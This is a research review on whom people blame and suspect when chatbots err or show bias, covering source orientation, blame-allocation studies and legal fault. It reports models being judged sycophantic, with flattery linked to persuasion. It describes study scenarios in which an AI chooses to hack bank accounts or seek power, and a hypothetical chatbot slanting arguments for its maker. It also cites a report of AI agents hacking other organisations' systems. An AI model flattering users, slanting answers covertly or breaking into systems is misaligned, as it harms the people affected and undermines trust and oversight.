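In Maier, Wong and colleagues' (2026) *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, participants discussed a charitable donation with a language model or another person, or received no advice. They judged the models more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to flatter or agree with them. They may have thought the flattery harmless, or the people who noticed it may not have been the ones who trusted the model. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, flattery was the strategy most closely associated with successful persuasion, so noticing it may not do much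 to protect people from being persuaded.

Maier and colleagues found that donations did not differ by whether people had talked to a model, talked to another person or received no advice. The models' higher trustworthiness ratings had no detectable effect on donations.

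## Whose motive it is: the system's or the developer's

Companies can profit from what their chatbots say about products, or about laws that affect the companies. Anyone who suspects a motive behind an answer therefore has to decide whether it is the chatbot's or the company's. Research on source orientation covers the related question of who users think is speaking.

### The computer or its programmer

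In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and his colleagues found that people were polite to computers and applied gender stereotypes to them, even though they knew that a computer is not a person. A review of *The Media Equation*, the 1996 book in which Byron Reeves and Nass presented much of this work, raised the possibility that people were really responding to whoever had shaped the machine, such as its programmer.

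Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, tested this explanation in two experiments. In the first, all participants had the same interaction with a computer, but the researchers told some that they were dealing with a computer and others that they were dealing with the software's programmers. The two groups should respond alike if computer users are always thinking of an unseen programmer, and differently if they normally respond to the computer itself.

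The groups differed in both experiments. The second replaced the programmer with a "networker", an imagined person in another room. Sundar and Nass concluded that people respond to a computer as an independent source of information.

This is good evidence that "the computer" is not just shorthand for the programmer, but it doesn't show whose motives people see behind what a computer tells them. Reporters can respond to a press secretary, and even like her, while assuming that everything she says serves the minister. The experiments also don't show whom people have in mind without being told, because even the computer group had been told that they were dealing with a computer.

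Aharoni and Fridlund (2007) found a similar effect of labels in a mock job interview. People showed more social expressions when they believed the interviewer was human than when they believed it was an artificially intelligent computer. Evidently they did not treat the computer as just a channel for a person behind it.

A choice between the computer and its programmer may be too narrow for a device connected to the internet. Solomon and Wash (2014) point out in *Human-What Interaction?* that its user is also dealing with servers, companies, other users and advertisers, and argue that nobody can engage with all of these at once. Their model distinguishes between being aware of a source, paying attention to it and engaging with it. A user absorbed in a conversation with a chatbot could know that a company runs it without thinking about the company during the conversation.

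### Whom chatbot users think they are talking to

In November 2019, interviewers in the Netherlands asked 24 people aged 18 to 78 to try customer service chatbots and say who or what they thought was replying. The interviewers avoided the word "chatbot" to avoid giving the answer away. Two women, aged 67 and 78, thought they had been writing to a human. One of them had reported a noise problem on the police website and believed the answers came from "Police officer Wout".

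The other 22 decided that something automated had answered them. Some described it as a robot or digital assistant, some as algorithms or preprogrammed answers, and some as a computer or server. Most decided this because of the speed of the replies or because the replies missed the point.

In the reported answers to this question, nobody named the company or its programmers, but people did mention them when discussing why a chatbot had a human name or face. A 19-year-old thought that "they" had added a picture so that customers would feel good about talking to a robot. A 21-year-old objected to a photograph of a real person. "Maybe fraud is too big a word," he said. "But they do deceive me." He thought he had been talking to a program, and he blamed the people who had set it up for the deception.

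These chatbots mostly looked for key words. Each one was on the website of the organisation it served, so it was clear whose it was. With a general-purpose chatbot, it may be less obvious what its maker stands to gain from a particular answer.

Some services, such as Character.AI, let people design characters for others to chat with. According to *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026), 10.49 percent of users' posts about Character.AI treated a character's personality as shaped by its creator or the wider community of users. If such a character behaves oddly, users may suspect the stranger who wrote its description rather than the system or the company.

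### Control and responsibility in the apology study

Ashktorab and colleagues asked their 162 participants to rate how far chatbots control, and are responsible for, their own decisions and actions (including what they "think, feel, and do") and the consequences. The average rating was 2.53 on a scale from 1 to 7. Participants then explained their ratings in their own words. Two researchers read the explanations separately, drew up categories and settled disagreements with the rest of the team.

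| Category | What the answers emphasised | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Program | A chatbot is only code and cannot take action | 39.49% |
| Human | People create and control chatbots, and users should check what they produce | 30.77% |
| Machine | A chatbot has no consciousness or emotions, so it cannot be morally accountable | 30.26% |
| Capability | Chatbots should be more capable or have more control | 2.56% |
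| Harm | A chatbot's decisions can cause harm | 1.54% |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent, so some answers must belong to more than one category. They also fit a total of 195 answers, the number of people recruited, rather than the 162 in the main analysis. The team left out the other 33, most of them because they had taken part in a pilot. If the shares include all 195 people, 60 gave an answer in the "human" category.

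The category behind the 31 percent figure also covers the responsibility of users, so the figure is not the share of people who suspect the developers. One quoted participant divided responsibility between the creators, who should make worthwhile tools, and the users, who should not misuse them. The question was about control and responsibility, and the study was about mistakes such as an invented citation, which can happen without anybody having a motive.

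However, the share who would hold developers responsible if asked directly is probably higher than 31 percent. The researchers reserved the "program" category for answers about the code itself rather than the person who wrote it. One participant in that category wrote that a chatbot "only does what it is coded to do", which leaves open what its developers were trying to achieve.

Few of these participants seem to have attributed a motive to the chatbot. On average, they rated chatbots only 2.39 out of 7 on a scale that covered intentions, desires, beliefs and having a mind of their own. About 2 percent of their explanations for these ratings described AI as deceptive or dangerous.

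### Four places to put a motive

Suppose a chatbot gives a user five arguments against a new tax on AI companies and only one in favour. The user could think the chatbot itself opposes the tax, perhaps because the tax would leave less money to run it. A more familiar suspicion is that the company trained or instructed it to argue this way. The user could also believe both, for example that the company, in trying to protect its profits, produced a chatbot that wants to protect them too. Or perhaps nobody had a motive, and the chatbot learned from text that happened to contain more objections to the tax than arguments for it.

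The user could test these ideas to some extent. If the company's interests explain the answer, the chatbot should also favor the company on other subjects, such as whether the company's products are safer than a rival's. If neither the company nor the chatbot has a motive, some of the chatbot's biases should help the company and others should hurt it. If the motive is the chatbot's own, it might persist after the company is sold to an owner who supports the tax.

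There is some evidence that people hold each of these beliefs. Many of the people who chatted with Day thought the chatbot itself had an agenda, and one man told Yun and colleagues that it was trying to impress him. In contrast, the engineer who attributed ChatGPT's false answers to "incompetence" evidently saw no motive behind them.

People show suspicion of the company or organisation behind a chatbot most clearly when researchers make that organisation's interests explicit, as in Zhao and colleagues' experiments with shopping and banking assistants and the British experiment with a persuasive political chatbot. The researchers did not ask participants in either study whether the chatbot had the same motive.

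Advertising makes the question harder, because an advertiser who pays for a recommendation also has a motive. No experiment seems to have put paid recommendations or a political slant into a chatbot's answers and then asked users whether they suspected the chatbot, its maker or whoever had paid. Asking users only how much they trust the chatbot would not show which of these they suspected.

### How people divide the blame

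More research compares how much people blame a machine with how much they blame its makers. Blame is an imperfect guide to motive, because we also blame people for carelessness, but it shows whether people think of the machine, the makers or both when something goes wrong.

In a study reported in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, participants divided responsibility in several scenarios among four parties. On average, they gave the programmer 40 percent, the company 35 percent, the government 17 percent and the AI 8 percent. People who saw more agency in the AI tended to give it a larger share (a correlation of 0.36) and the company a smaller one (−0.19).

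The shares add up to 100, so a larger share for the AI meant a smaller one for somebody else. The difference seems to have come mostly from the company's share, which had a correlation of −0.44 with the AI's, compared with −0.11 for the programmer's. Perhaps people see an AI as standing in for the company when it acts, much as an employee would, but still hold the programmer responsible for how it was built.

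With separate ratings for each party, blaming one does not require excusing another. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave people in Britain and the United States a story in which an AI hacks bank accounts, and asked how much each party was to blame, from 0 to 100. About 160 people each read one of three versions:

| What happened in the story | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
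|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking accounts | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and it chose hacking | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| The AI decided to seek power, and chose hacking to get money for it | 49.4 | 73.2 |

Participants blamed the AI much more when it had chosen the crime on its own. But they blamed it no more for stealing to gain power for itself than for stealing to carry out the user's innocent request. So someone may blame an AI heavily without thinking it had a goal of its own.

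Carro and Lagnado then added the developer to the story. In one version, the developer had skipped the security tests. In the other, the developer had found that the AI could attack banks but released it anyway to beat its competitors to market. The 159 participants thought the developer was a major cause of the losses in both versions, although it was only distantly connected to the theft. Compared with the earlier participants, who had not read about a developer, they saw the user as less of a cause, especially when the user had asked only for money. They rated the AI about the same as the earlier participants had.

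People can hold a system and its maker responsible at the same time. Surprisingly, the developer that knowingly put speed first did not get significantly more blame than the one that never ran the tests. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the commercial motive, because the user also behaved differently in the two versions, openly ordering a crime in one of them.

### When the AI is not allowed to be at fault

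A chatbot cannot be a defendant in law, so any blame people would give it has to go elsewhere. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 199 Americans acted as jurors, each judging two of four cases. The cases involved a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost business data. Jurors divided the fault among the victim, the AI's user, the AI and the deployer (the company that had put the AI into service). The researchers then told them that an AI is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it.

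At first, 36 percent of the jurors gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. Their explanations were mostly about who had done what. One juror gave an AI 65 percent of the fault for deleting the data and gave the company none, because the company "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Another reduced the AI's share in the manuscript case because "it is up to the deployer to teach it".

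Three jurors in the manuscript case began with exactly the same division, which makes it easy to see where the AI's 15 percent went:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors, before | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Juror A, after | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Juror B, after | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Juror C, after | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Juror A moved the AI's whole share of the blame to the company that deployed it. Juror B increased everyone else's share in proportion. Juror C put more blame on the victim and the user, and less on the company than before.

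Of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI, 71 moved at least part of the AI's share to the victim or the user. Many did this the way Juror B did, which is a reasonable way to reassign the missing share and resembles what American courts often do when one defendant cannot pay. After allowing for proportional increases, Nguyen and colleagues still found extra blame for the victim or user in 26 of 95 verdicts.

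Jurors who saw more agency in the AI systems they used every day were hardly more likely to blame the AI in the cases. The correlation was 0.12, much weaker than the 0.36 in the earlier study of responsibility, and the data were also consistent with no correlation. The jurors had just learned a legal test of fault, so they may have relied less on their general impressions of AI. The agency questions were also not about the AI systems in the cases.

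### A program without motives can still serve someone's

A user may be right that a chatbot is only a program and wants nothing, but its answers can still serve its developer's motives, just as a butcher can set scales to show too much weight. The company chooses what the chatbot learns from, which answers to reward in training and what instructions to give it. The developer's aims matter even more if the chatbot really does only what it was programmed to do.

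Some people clearly see this, including the 21-year-old with the customer service chatbot and a woman in Yun and colleagues' study who was careful about what she told Day. She thought "the Internet would judge me" if others read the conversation, but she wasn't worried that the AI would judge her. Eight of the 22 participants deliberately limited what they revealed.

We don't know how many people make the mistake. We can't tell from the answers in the apology study, because someone who writes "just code" may or may not go on to think about the company. If Solomon and Wash are right, many users who trust a chatbot too much hold no false belief about it. They would agree that the company has commercial interests if asked, but would not be thinking about the company while reading the chatbot's answer.

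Users can also be too suspicious of the company. An AI company has an obvious reason to dislike a tax on AI companies, but this doesn't show that it influenced the five arguments against the tax, or that the arguments are bad. A user who dismisses every answer that suits the company will reject some good ones.

### Shielding the developer or overlooking the system

*Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, the 26-entity study, warns that if people gave an AI as much moral agency as a corporation, its developers might escape responsibility for the harm it does. This is less alarming for now, because the study's participants rated all 14 AI systems far below a corporation in moral agency. The paper also describes an experiment by Stuart and Kneer in which a human, a corporation or a robot chose a fertiliser that polluted the groundwater. People blamed the robot less than the human or the corporation.

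The link between seeing agency in an AI and blaming the company less is still concerning, even though the AI's average share was only 8 percent. The way an AI is described can also reduce the blame people receive without making the AI seem more like a person. When Carro and Lagnado described the hacking AI as two components, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out, average blame for the user who had only asked for money was 28, compared with 50 among earlier participants who read about a single AI. That version of the story did not mention the developer, so we can't tell whether the developer would also be blamed less.

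Seeing a chatbot purely as its maker's instrument, and not as an agent, can also mislead people. They may look for somebody who wanted the result and pay too little attention to behaviour that nobody wanted. Nguyen and colleagues mention that in 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into other organisations' systems. Asking what the companies stood to gain would have been a poor way to predict this.

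People who see an AI system as a tool can still take its faults seriously, just as engineers investigate faulty brakes without supposing that the car wants to crash. But a system that works toward a goal can adapt in ways a brake can't. If an AI that has been hacking one bank to make money is blocked, it may try another bank. Someone who thinks of the first theft as a single fault might fix that fault and expect no further trouble.

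People can watch the system and also hold its maker to account. American law treats employees as agents with motives of their own, and still makes employers answer for much of what their employees do at work. In a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues cite, the jury found an employee 19 percent at fault and the employer 45 percent. The court held the employer responsible for both shares, a total of 64 percent.
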